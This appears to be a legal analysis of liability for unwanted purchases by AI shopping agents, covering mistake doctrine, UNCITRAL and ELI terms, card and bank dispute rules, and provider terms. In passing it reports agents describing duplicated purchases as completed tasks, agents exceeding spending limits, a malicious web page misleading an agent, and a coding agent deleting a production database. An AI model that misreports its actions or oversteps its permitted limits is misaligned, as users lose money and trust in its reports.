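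Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the e-mail was key. His test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and B2C2 had recognised a breakdown as soon as it looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a right to review the results, and that a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

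Lord Mance's approach seems better for absurd prices, because the majority's test favours a programmer who never thinks about strange cases. But the majority had reason to worry about certainty, because B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

The majority's test covers deterministic programs, and AI agents generally aren't deterministic. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But Maya's case depends on what the seller knew, and the seller's checkout is probably an ordinary deterministic program. Its programmers presumably knew that people sometimes order twice by mistake and sometimes on purpose. They had no reason to think that only a mistaken buyer would place a second order, so Maya would lose.

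She would probably fail at an earlier step, because her mistake was about whether she already had a ticket, not about the ticket's price or date. US law is broader here, since a basic assumption doesn't have to be a term of the contract.

Quoine also argued that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched, meaning it had received a benefit it had no good legal reason to keep. The argument failed because a valid contract is such a reason. Maya likewise can't reclaim the second $380 as a mistaken payment while the second contract stands.

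### An optional rule for unexpected actions

In 2024, UNCITRAL returned to the question it had left to the courts in 2005. Article 8 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting is an optional provision, because some of those involved in the drafting feared that it would interfere with national contract law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it stops the other party from relying on an action by someone's automated system if both of these conditions hold:

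- The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Both conditions can be met without examining what a programmer was thinking. Article 8 also covers errors in programming and transmission, and unexpected actions by systems that work as designed.

A principal can most easily escape a contract made in error when the price is absurd. Suppose Maya's agent bids for a ticket on a marketplace and offers $38,000 instead of $380. She couldn't reasonably have expected a bid of 100 times the normal price from an agent with a $1,500 budget. The seller didn't know her budget, but it should have known that nobody means to pay that much. It therefore couldn't hold her to the bid, even if its programmers had never considered that an agent might make one like it.

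The duplicate ticket is a harder case. Maya didn't expect it, but the test under article 8 is what she could reasonably have expected, and information about the system can affect that. If the provider had warned her that the agent might repeat a purchase after a timeout, the seller could argue that she should have expected the duplicate. According to the guide to the Model Law, though, such information may not be decisive if the user couldn't readily understand it. Whether the seller should have known depends mainly on whether both orders named her as the attendee.

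The table shows the result of applying each test to the two situations. These results are inferences, because none of the tests has an established application to AI shopping agents.

| Test | Released from the $38,000 bid? | Released from a duplicate in Maya's name? | Released from a duplicate with no name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unilateral mistake | Probably | Possibly | Probably not |
| *Quoine* majority | Uncertain | Probably not | Probably not |
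| Lord Mance's dissent | Probably | Possibly | Probably not |
| Model Law article 8 | Yes | Probably | Probably not |

The *Quoine* majority's approach gives an uncertain answer on the $38,000 bid. Price is a term, so the mistake could count, but the result would then depend on what the seller's programmers had contemplated. Lord Mance's approach is less useful for duplicates than for absurd prices. He relied on B2C2 having recognised the error at once, and left open whether a court should help when the other party merely ought to have recognised it.

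### Settling the question by contract

Businesses don't have to wait for a legislature to adopt article 8. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer terms that companies can put into a framework agreement or a marketplace's rules. They wrote the terms for the European Law Institute, which proposes improvements to European law, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 28, 2026 version was a working draft that the Institute had not yet adopted.

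Term MCT4 makes a business responsible for what its automated system does, then gives four options for treating an "unexpected outcome". Three of those options depend on a definition of that phrase elsewhere in the contract, for which the draft provides three alternatives. To see how the definitions differ, suppose Maya's firm uses an agent to book travel on a business marketplace. The firm sets a limit of $450 for a room, and the agent books one at $480.

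Under the contract-based definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes that the contract sets for the system. The room qualifies only if the contract itself contains the $450 limit. Under the reasonableness-based definition, an action is unexpected if the parties could not reasonably have expected it, given the system's nature and purposes. A room $30 over an undisclosed limit probably doesn't meet that test.

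The definition based on the user's settings gives a different answer. An outcome is unexpected if it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The room at $480 seems to qualify, even if the hotel could not see the limit. A separate term requires users to match their settings to the contract, which may narrow the definition, but a hotel should still be wary of agreeing to it.

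A duplicate ticket would qualify under the definition based on the contract if the marketplace's rules allowed only one ticket per attendee, and under the definition based on settings if the firm had told its agent to buy exactly one. Neither definition depends on whether the seller could have noticed the duplicate, so both can release a buyer where article 8 would not.

The four options in MCT4 differ mainly in what the buyer has to do:

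| Option | Effect of an unexpected outcome | If the buyer says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The buyer isn't bound | Still not bound |
| B | The buyer must object promptly, and both parties may then agree to release it | Bound |
| C | The buyer isn't bound but must promptly say so, or promptly accept the outcome instead | Unclear |
| D | The buyer isn't bound if it promptly says so | Bound |

Option B depends on whether the buyer could reasonably have expected the action, rather than on a definition. It gives the buyer little more than a right to ask, since the seller can refuse. Option A is simple but leaves the seller unsure whether it has made a sale. Option C requires the buyer to give notice but doesn't state what happens if the buyer fails to do so.

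Option D seems to suit a duplicated purchase best, because a seller that is told quickly can offer the ticket to someone else. However, it doesn't specify whether "promptly" is measured from the purchase or from when the buyer discovers it. In Li's tests, agents usually reported a duplicated action as a completed task, so a firm could easily miss a deadline that began with the purchase. UETA avoids this problem by measuring from when the individual learns of the error.

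Under another optional term, a business loses the protection if it used a system the contract didn't allow. A firm that switched to a new agent without updating the agreed list of allowed systems might have to pay for whatever the new agent bought.

### What the buyer has to give back

A buyer who avoids a purchase usually has to return what it received, which can be difficult if the transaction is already partly complete. Suppose the firm's agent twice orders the ten folding chairs for the firm's stand. All 20 arrive, and the staff use 12 before anyone notices.

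Under section 10 of UETA, an individual who used even one chair from the second order would lose the right to avoid it. The Convention is slightly more lenient, because only a material benefit defeats the right. Both rules are stricter than the general law. As UNCITRAL acknowledges, many legal systems let the mistaken party avoid the contract even after benefiting from it, and prevent a windfall through restitution, which means giving back what one received. A court might therefore let the firm avoid the second order for mistake, return the unused chairs and pay something for the two it used.

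Article 8 of the Model Law prevents the seller from relying on the second order, but it doesn't cover returns, so other law has to determine what happens to the chairs. MCT4 doesn't cover returns either, so businesses that adopt it should add a term about returns and who pays for them.

The seller's position can change as well. If the conference sold out after Maya's agent bought two tickets, the seller may have turned away another buyer for the second ticket. Lord Mance was willing to undo the trades in *Quoine* partly because nobody had shown that kind of harm.

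As with ratification, Maya is better off because her agent sent two separate orders. If it had sent a single order for two tickets, avoiding that order under UETA could have left her with no ticket at all.

### Maya's second ticket and her flight

For the second ticket, Maya's most realistic argument is unilateral mistake. Section 10's rule on security procedures helps her only if she and the seller had agreed on one, and the individual's right probably doesn't cover an error by her own agent. If both tickets carry her name, she can argue that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, but she must still overcome the objection that her agent took the risk by reordering without checking. If neither ticket carries a name, she will probably lose, because having to pay $380 for an unwanted ticket is hardly unconscionable.

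Maya's case also depends on which fault caused the duplicate. After a lost acknowledgement, her agent falsely believed that she had no ticket. After a late commit, that belief was still true when the agent reordered. The law of mistake generally covers false beliefs about existing facts rather than bad predictions, so in the second case Maya would have to argue that her agent was mistaken about the first order, which was still in the seller's queue when the agent assumed it had failed.

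Her prompt objection and unused ticket, which protect her against ratification, would also help her under section 10 if a court accepted Stern and Greenwood's reading. She would only need to add that she doesn't intend to be bound by the second order, and to offer to return the ticket.

She has no comparable argument about the flight. Her agent bought the flight she wanted, at a price within her budget, so the purchase was neither an error under section 10 nor an unexpected action under article 8. She assumed a hotel room would be available, and a court might call that a basic assumption, but the airline received an ordinary booking three weeks before departure and had no reason to know she still needed a room. She therefore can't use the law of mistake to undo the $620 purchase.

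## Reversing the payment or the trade

Maya may be able to get money back from her bank or card issuer even if she can't avoid the contract. But the bank decides only whether to reverse the payment, not whether she owed it. If it refunds the $380 and the second contract stands, the seller can still sue her for the price. Few sellers would sue over $380, but a firm's supplier might well sue over a larger invoice.

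| | The contract stands | There is no contract, or it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| **The payment stands** | The purchase is complete | The seller owes Maya a refund |
| **The bank reverses the payment** | Maya still owes the price | Neither owes the other money |

Quoine lost its case because it reversed transfers while the trades behind them were still binding.

In the United States, Maya's rights against the bank depend on how she paid. For consumers, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s Regulation E covers payments from a bank account, including debit card purchases, and its Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the UCC covers most transfers between businesses.

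### Debit cards

According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, Regulation E also covers person-to-person payments and transfers through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that handles direct deposits and many bill payments. If the customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank bears most or all of the loss.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone an "access device", such as a debit card or a payment code, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop honouring them.

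Suppose Maya's agent had used her debit card to book a room at $480, over her $450 limit. If a human assistant had done this, the exception would apply. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes a consumer "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave them.

Under Regulation E, a "person" can be a human or an organisation but not software, but that probably doesn't help Maya. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent is treated as the initiator, she gave that company access to her account.

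She might have a better argument if the agent paid through a wallet that issues a token for each purchase. She could then argue, though this is untested, that she gave permission for one payment and never handed over her card. But the definition of an access device extends to "other means" of initiating a transfer, which may include the wallet.

However, the CFPB treats transfers as unauthorised if a criminal obtained the access device by fraud or robbery. A fake shopping app that collected Maya's card details would fit that description. The outcome is less clear when a malicious web page misleads a genuine agent, because Maya gave that agent access willingly.

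Maya can stop the exception from applying to future transfers by notifying her bank. Disconnecting the agent in its own app is sensible, but it doesn't count as notice to the bank. Notice also doesn't cover payments the agent has already made.

Inteligencia (2026) reported in a blog post, *AI Agent Liability*, that Citi, PNC and Citizens now have terms that hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. These terms seem largely to repeat the exception already in Regulation E. A bank can't use them to go further, because the federal statute behind the regulation doesn't let consumers waive the rights it gives them.

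### Whether a duplicate debit is an error

A consumer can also dispute an "incorrect" transfer, which the CFPB lists as a separate error from an unauthorised one. The regulation doesn't specify whether a duplicate transfer counts as incorrect, so that has to depend on what the bank was supposed to do.

If Maya's agent sent one order and the seller's system charged her twice, the second debit is probably an error, because it matches no instruction from her side. If the agent sent two orders, the mistake happened before the payment system was involved. The bank transferred the amount requested for each order, so it can reasonably answer that it made the right transfers. Her wallet's approval record would strengthen her case if it showed approval for one ticket, but the bank could still point to the access she had given the agent.

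Regulation E does not give consumers a general right to dispute a purchase when the goods are wrong or never arrive. A debit card customer with that complaint must rely on the seller, the card network's rules or whatever the bank offers voluntarily.

Maya also has to tell her bank that there was an error. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors*, a customer who only asks whether a payment went through doesn't start the dispute process. An agent that only checks her account after a timeout therefore hasn't protected her rights, even if it finds the duplicate. She generally has 60 days to report the error after the bank sends the first statement showing it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 90 calendar days for a debit card purchase if it provisionally credits her account.

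### Credit cards

A credit card gives her more options. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* explains that card issuers have two separate obligations when a customer disputes a purchase. They must investigate billing errors and, in some cases, let the customer raise against them the arguments she has against the seller.

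Credit card customers have better protection against unauthorised use than debit card customers, who can lose far more if they report it late. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a cardholder's liability at $50, and a cardholder owes nothing when a stranger orders online with only the card number and other details printed on the card. But use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority. The regulation leaves the question of authority to state law, and its commentary repeats the rule about family members and co-workers who exceed their authority. Maya gave her agent the card, so she will probably have to rely on another protection.

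**Billing errors** include charges for goods or services that the consumer didn't accept, or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* gives delivery of the wrong quantity as an example, but whether two tickets is the wrong quantity depends on what the parties agreed. If a reasonable seller would have recognised the second order as a repeat, the parties agreed on one ticket and the seller delivered two. If the orders made two contracts, the seller delivered one ticket under each, as agreed. The card dispute therefore depends on the same question as the contract dispute, but a bank employee decides it from a few documents.

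Maya's written notice must reach the issuer within 60 days after the issuer sent the first statement showing the charge. She doesn't have to complain to the seller first. The issuer has to acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve the matter within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, it can't try to collect the $380 or report her as delinquent for withholding it. If all three charges are on one statement, she can pay $1,000 of the $1,380 without losing the interest-free period on the part she pays.

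**Claims and defences** are the arguments she could raise against the seller, such as unilateral mistake. If the seller won't settle the dispute, section 1026.12(c) lets her raise most of them against the card issuer and withhold payment. It doesn't create new arguments, so a mistake that wouldn't release her from the contract won't work against the card issuer either. It also excludes tort claims, which would rule out a negligent misrepresentation claim like Jake Moffatt's against Air Canada.

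Maya must also first try in good faith to resolve the dispute with the seller. The purchase must exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place, so a distant ticket seller may argue that hers took place too far away. She can withhold only what she still owes for the disputed purchase when she first notifies the issuer or seller. If she has already paid the card bill in full, she loses this right, but she can still report a billing error within the time limit.

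Under the commentary, if the only billing error is that the statement misidentified the purchase, the issuer can correct the description and refund related charges without having to cancel what the consumer owes for the purchase.

Refunds can go wrong in the same ways as purchases. Suppose Maya's agent asks the ticket seller for a refund while she disputes the charge with her card issuer, and each credits her $380. The issuer generally can't take back a credit after the deadline for resolving the dispute, even if new evidence shows there was no error. But the commentary makes an exception for double refunds, so the issuer can reverse its credit once the seller's has arrived.

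A firm has fewer of these rights. The right to raise claims and defences applies only to consumer credit. The cap on liability for unauthorised use also covers business cards, but an organisation with 10 or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to give it up. If Maya's firm has such an agreement, its card contract may matter more than Regulation Z.

### What card networks and ChatGPT Wallet add

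Card networks run their own dispute systems, usually called chargebacks, in which the buyer's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank. Their rules can be more generous than federal law. For instance, major networks generally promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorised transactions. Visa's rules have a dispute category for duplicate processing, but it covers only a single transaction that went through more than once. A seller can defeat the dispute by showing that there were two separate purchases, and two order records from Maya's agent look like good evidence of that.

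Kiplinger reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. This may be the most useful protection for Maya, because it covers the agent's mistake rather than the seller's. It would cover a duplicate only if the terms treat a correct order sent twice as an incorrect purchase.

ChatGPT Wallet doesn't appear to add a comparable promise. Under the arrangement OpenAI announced, Maya has only her card's existing dispute rights and whatever the seller agrees to.

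Those rights work best when nobody approved the payment or the seller failed to deliver. Wagman describes the remaining cases as "authorized, delivered, and wrong". Maya's flight is an unusual example because the flight itself is fine, but she has nowhere to stay when she lands.

### What a bank can see of the instruction

A bank can't easily judge whether an agent went beyond its instructions if it never received them. The Clearing House, a company owned by large banks that runs payment systems, held a panel on this problem at its annual conference in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The panelists examined how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated. They also discussed the different grounds for disputing credit and debit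 purchases, and the risk that one shopping errand could give software more access to a bank account than the purchase requires. (A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions.)

In Maya's case, the bank would see a $620 payment to an airline and two payments of $380 to a ticket seller. It could notice the identical amounts, but it couldn't tell that she wanted only one ticket or that the flight was useful only with a room at $450 or less.

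Banks' fraud checks may not fill the gap. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* that two industry leaders thought banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software acting as the customer. A stolen card often produces unusual purchases, whereas Maya's agent made an ordinary purchase once more than it should have.

If banks could see the full instruction, they could resolve more of these disputes correctly, but they would also have a detailed record of what their customers want and why. Seeing the instruction wouldn't change the legal test, either. Under the current exceptions for people who exceed their authority, Maya may have to pay even if she proves that her agent disobeyed her.

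### Duplicate bank transfers

Businesses often pay by bank transfer instead of by card. Suppose Maya's firm buys four conference tickets for $1,520 and tells its agent to wire the money. The agent sends the instruction to the firm's bank, gets no answer, and sends it again, so the seller receives $3,040.

Section 4A-205 of the UCC covers three kinds of error in a payment order: the wrong recipient, too large an amount, and an "erroneously transmitted duplicate" of an earlier order. The sender gets relief only if it and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. The sender must also prove that its side followed the procedure and that the bank would have caught the error if it had done the same.

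For example, the firm and its bank might have agreed that every wire would carry an invoice number and that the bank would hold any repeat for review. If the agent put the same number on both wires and the bank sent the repeat anyway, the firm wouldn't have to pay for the duplicate, and the bank would have to recover the extra $1,520 from the seller. If the agent gave the retry a new number, or if the firm had never agreed on a procedure like this with its bank, section 4A-205 wouldn't help, and the firm would have to recover the money from the seller.

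The invoice number works here like an idempotency key. This Article 4A rule dates from the 1980s, well before UETA adopted a similar one for electronic contracts, and it is still one of the few legal rules that explicitly address duplicate instructions.

Even if the firm qualifies, once the bank notifies it of the payment, it must use ordinary care to discover the error and report it within a reasonable time, which can't exceed 90 days. Otherwise it is liable for any loss the bank proves the delay caused. The firm could therefore lose money if its agent reads the bank's notice and reports no error.

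Under section 4A-211, a sender can **cancel a payment order** if the bank receives the cancellation in time to act on it before accepting the order. After that, cancellation generally requires the bank's consent. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the transfer must also have been unauthorised or have resulted from one of a few listed mistakes, such as a duplicate order. If that bank has already paid the recipient, it can recover the money only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows.

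Section 4A-211 also limits late commits. If a bank hasn't accepted a payment order by the end of the fifth business day after the order was due for execution or payment, the order is automatically cancelled, and the bank can no longer accept it. Li found that few online services publish this sort of limit on delay. A careful agent could wait until the deadline passes and then check once before paying again, although five business days is a long time to wait for a $1,520 payment.

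Article 4A doesn't apply to a transfer that Regulation E governs, so Maya can't use these rules for her debit card. They would cover a traditional wire from her personal account.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A major case in the law of mistaken payments began on August 11, 2020. Citibank, which handled payments on a large loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent about $894 million, mostly from its own funds.

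The cause was a workaround in Citibank's loan software. To make the interest payment, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal account by ticking three boxes and entering the account in each. They ticked only the box labelled "principal", so the software sent the principal to the lenders.

A contractor entered the transaction, another checked it, and a Citibank manager gave final approval. All three misunderstood the boxes in the same way. A warning that money would leave the bank didn't stop them, because they expected the interest to go out. Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept roughly $500 million.

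Someone who receives money by mistake ordinarily has to return it, but New York law has an exception called discharge for value. A creditor can keep a mistaken payment if it satisfies a debt owed to the creditor, and the creditor neither caused the mistake nor had notice of it. The leading case is *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica International* (1991). A customer told its bank to pay Banque Worms about $2 million and cancelled the instruction a few hours later, but the bank sent the money anyway. New York's highest court let Banque Worms keep the payment because the customer owed it that money.

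In February 2021, a federal district court in New York applied the same exception to Revlon's lenders and ruled in their favor. The payments matched what Revlon owed them to the penny, and the judge thought it would have seemed almost irrational to think that a sophisticated bank had made a mistake of that size.

The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the outcome in September 2022. Revlon owed the money, but not until 2023, and the court held that the exception protects only a creditor who is entitled to payment at the time it is made. The court also found that the lenders had enough warning that they were required to ask about the payment. Revlon appeared unable to repay the loan, nobody had given the usual notice of early repayment, and the debt had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

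The appeal court's reading seems better. A lender that unexpectedly receives full repayment from a company in serious financial trouble can easily call to check. But Citibank needed two years and an appeal to establish its right to recover money that everyone agreed it had sent by accident.

The timing rule also matters when an agent pays twice. Once Maya's firm has paid $1,520 for four tickets, it owes the seller nothing more, so the duplicate payment discharges no debt and the seller should have to return it. If the firm also owed the seller $1,520 on another invoice that was already due, the seller might be able to keep the duplicate as payment for that invoice. The firm would lose little unless it had a reason to dispute that invoice.

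The exception is less helpful to Maya herself. If her second ticket order made a contract, she owed $380 immediately, and the seller can keep it without relying on any special rule. If the order made no contract, she owed nothing, and the seller must return the money unless it has another defence.

### Knight Capital's unwanted trades

Stock exchanges rarely let anyone reverse a trade just because a computer sent the order by mistake. Knight Capital, then one of the largest trading firms in the United States, learned this on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an October 2013 order.

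Knight had written new code for its order-routing system, which ran on eight servers. A technician failed to install it on one of them, and nobody checked. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg, so customer orders with that setting triggered the old function on that server.

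The system divided each customer's order into smaller orders for the market. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending them once the customer's order had been filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting Power Peg, so Power Peg could no longer detect a filled order and kept sending more smaller orders.

This resembles a lost acknowledgement inside Knight's own system. The exchange confirmed the trades, but the code that controlled repeat orders didn't use the confirmations. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into millions of market orders, resulting in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

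While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where Knight had installed it correctly, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those servers too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million and also paid a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's case.

Exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but in practice the test depends mainly on how far the price was from a reference price, not on whether the trader meant to trade. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed, exchanges adopted fixed thresholds so that traders would know which trades would stand. For events affecting 20 or more stocks, the price generally had to be at least 30% away from the reference price. Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades only in the handful of stocks whose prices had moved that far. The rest stood, even though Knight had wanted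 almost none of them.

The rule was hard on Knight, but there were good reasons for it. The people on the other side of its trades had often bought or sold again within seconds, so cancelling millions of trades would have left many of them with positions they hadn't chosen. An exchange can also compare prices quickly, whereas investigating what each trader intended could take months.

A similar rule for online shopping would help a buyer whose agent bid $38,000 for a $380 ticket, but it wouldn't help with the duplicate, which cost the normal price.

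### Maya's charges

The results below are inferences from the rules above. They assume that Maya reports any problem on time and that no card network or issuer offers something better.

| Charge | If she used a credit card | If she used a debit card | Would she still owe the price after a refund from the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, $620 | No ground for a dispute | No ground for a dispute | Yes |
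| The ticket she wanted, $380 | No ground for a dispute | No ground for a dispute | Yes |
| Extra ticket, if the seller processed one order twice, $380 | Probably a billing error | Probably an error | Probably not |
| Extra ticket, if her agent sent two orders, $380 | A billing error if the orders made one contract; otherwise she needs a defence such as mistake | Probably no error | Only if the second contract stands |

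Her agent sent two orders, so the last row applies. She is better off if she used a credit card, and even better off if both tickets carry her name. She should first ask the seller for a refund, since that is quickest and preserves her right to raise claims and defences. If the seller refuses, she should dispute one $380 charge in writing and identify the order she doesn't want. If she disputes both charges, she could lose the ticket she needs.

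She has weak grounds for any kind of dispute over the flight. She authorised it, the airline is ready to fly her, and the payment was for the correct amount. If she told her card issuer that she had never approved the purchase, the claim would be false, and the airline could produce the booking in her name. She could still try to recover the $620 under the fare's cancellation terms or any refund rights that apply to air travel, or she could find a room and use the ticket.

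## Who bears the loss between user, provider and merchant

Suppose the ticket seller refuses a refund, the card issuer rejects Maya's dispute, the airline keeps the fare and every hotel in the city is full. She has lost all $1,380, and to recover any of it she needs a legal claim against the agent's provider or the ticket seller.

Whoever Maya pursues will first argue that she could have lost less. The law generally doesn't compensate people for losses they could reasonably have avoided. If one hotel has a room at $480, she can't sensibly abandon a $1,000 trip because the room is $30 over her $450 limit. She should book it, which reduces her loss to $410, made up of the $380 duplicate ticket and the extra $30 for the room.

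### What the provider's terms leave her

The Dots section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) states, "You are responsible for transactions made on your behalf." It also requires users to give appropriate purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these responsibilities to September 30, the day after Dots launched, in its record *GPT Builder Sole Responsibility For Content*. ChatGPT Wallet has additional terms.

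The quoted sentence might mean only that Maya, rather than OpenAI, has to pay the merchant, which is probably true anyway. Courts tend to read an unclear term against the company that wrote it, but that wouldn't help her much, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) provide the service "as is", exclude indirect losses and cap OpenAI's liability.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are stricter. They make the user responsible for all "Actions" that Claude, its AI model, takes on their behalf, and warn that these "may not be error free or operate as you intended". They exclude Anthropic's liability for direct as well as indirect losses, as far as the law allows. The user must also cover Anthropic's costs if someone else brings a claim over the user's use of the service, which OpenAI requires only of businesses. If the ticket seller sued Anthropic over a duplicate order, Maya might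 have to pay Anthropic's legal fees.

Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, part of a project on the duties AI agents should owe their users, surveyed four consumer products in April 2026, including Google's Gemini. The table shows three companies' liability caps for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year.

| Company | Cap on liability | Most the user could recover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
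| Google | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |

None of these would cover even the duplicate ticket. The cost of the flight is even harder to recover, because a flight that is useless without a room looks like an indirect loss.

California law, which governs OpenAI's terms, doesn't let a company cap its liability for harm it causes wilfully, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). A badly designed retry isn't wilful harm, so this exception wouldn't cover it. OpenAI has separate terms for European consumers, and European courts can strike out unfair terms in consumer contracts, so a cap might not be enforceable there.

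Maya could at least bring her claim cheaply in small claims court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, but exempt individual claims brought in small claims court. The terms also bar class actions, which probably matters more, because few people will fight over $380 on their own, even if the same bug has cost thousands of other users as much.

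The user may find that each party's terms direct her elsewhere. The provider tells her to contact her bank, the bank probably treats the purchase as hers, and a seller with terms like Ticketmaster's says she should have checked her account. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers.

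### Negligence and the duties of an agent

A negligence claim would require Maya to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that the carelessness caused her loss. Carelessness may be easy to show, because her agent reordered without checking. If the seller accepted idempotency keys, it is also hard to defend software that didn't send one, since the keys sharply reduced duplicates in Li's tests.

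Duty is the difficult part of Maya's negligence claim, because she lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, a party to a contract generally can't use negligence law to recover purely financial losses that arise from the contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a homeowner's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to modify his loan. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under these terms" and, unlike Anthropic's, doesn't mention negligence, so Maya could argue that it doesn't cover a negligence claim. But the economic loss rule would probably bar that claim, and the more she relies on the contract instead, the more likely the cap is to apply.

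Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. A late commit raises the same problem for the user, because an agent that checks first may still buy two tickets. If nobody was careless, negligence law leaves the loss with Maya, however much she can prove.

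The user might do better with a claim about what the agent told her. Suppose it wrongly reported that it had bought one ticket, and she therefore let a 24-hour cancellation period pass. Her claim would resemble Jake Moffatt's successful claim against Air Canada. American courts are also more willing to award damages for purely financial losses when they result from careless information than from careless service. However, Moffatt was entitled to trust the airline's website, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tell users not to rely on their systems' reports without checking them.

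All of these claims treat the provider as a supplier. If it were Maya's legal agent, it would owe her much more. A company can be a legal agent, though a program can't, and travel agencies often are. Under the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency*, an agent must act loyally, follow the principal's instructions and use the care normal for that kind of work. Maya would argue that the provider offered to book travel on her behalf and under her control, which is close to the definition of agency.

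Loyal Agents found that none of the four consumer products' terms expressly denied agency or accepted a duty of loyalty, although OpenAI's and xAI's business terms do expressly deny agency. A denial wouldn't necessarily be decisive, because courts look at the relationship rather than the label. The provider's best argument is that it never agreed to act for Maya in particular, but only rented her software to which she gave the instructions.

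That answer seems likely to succeed for now, though it sounds less convincing when the same company advertises a personal agent that makes the user's travel arrangements. Even winning might not help Maya much, because the Restatement makes the duty of care subject to the parties' agreement, so "as is" terms could reduce it.

### Product liability and the defence of autonomy

Product liability would spare Maya from proving carelessness, because manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software as a product. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent launched in September would fall under the older rules, unless a later update changed it substantially enough to count as a new product.

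If Maya lived in Europe, the directive wouldn't help her recover her $1,380. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Her loss on an unwanted ticket is purely economic, and according to the directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose), such a loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. American product liability law has broadly the same limit, and American courts also disagree about when software is a product.

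If her agent had crashed and then deleted her family photographs while trying to recover, she could have a claim under the directive. Contract terms such as OpenAI's cap can't reduce liability under it. But the directive doesn't cover data for professional use. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a storage volume holding the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A European firm in the same position would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

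Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So the provider can't defend itself by saying that nobody told the agent to order twice. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

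The act leaves most of Maya's difficulties in place:

- It creates no new claim, so she still has to get past the economic loss rule.
- Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault. The provider could blame Maya for a vague instruction and the seller for a slow queue.
- It doesn't mention caps on liability.
- It doesn't specify whether "harm" includes having to pay for something under a contract.

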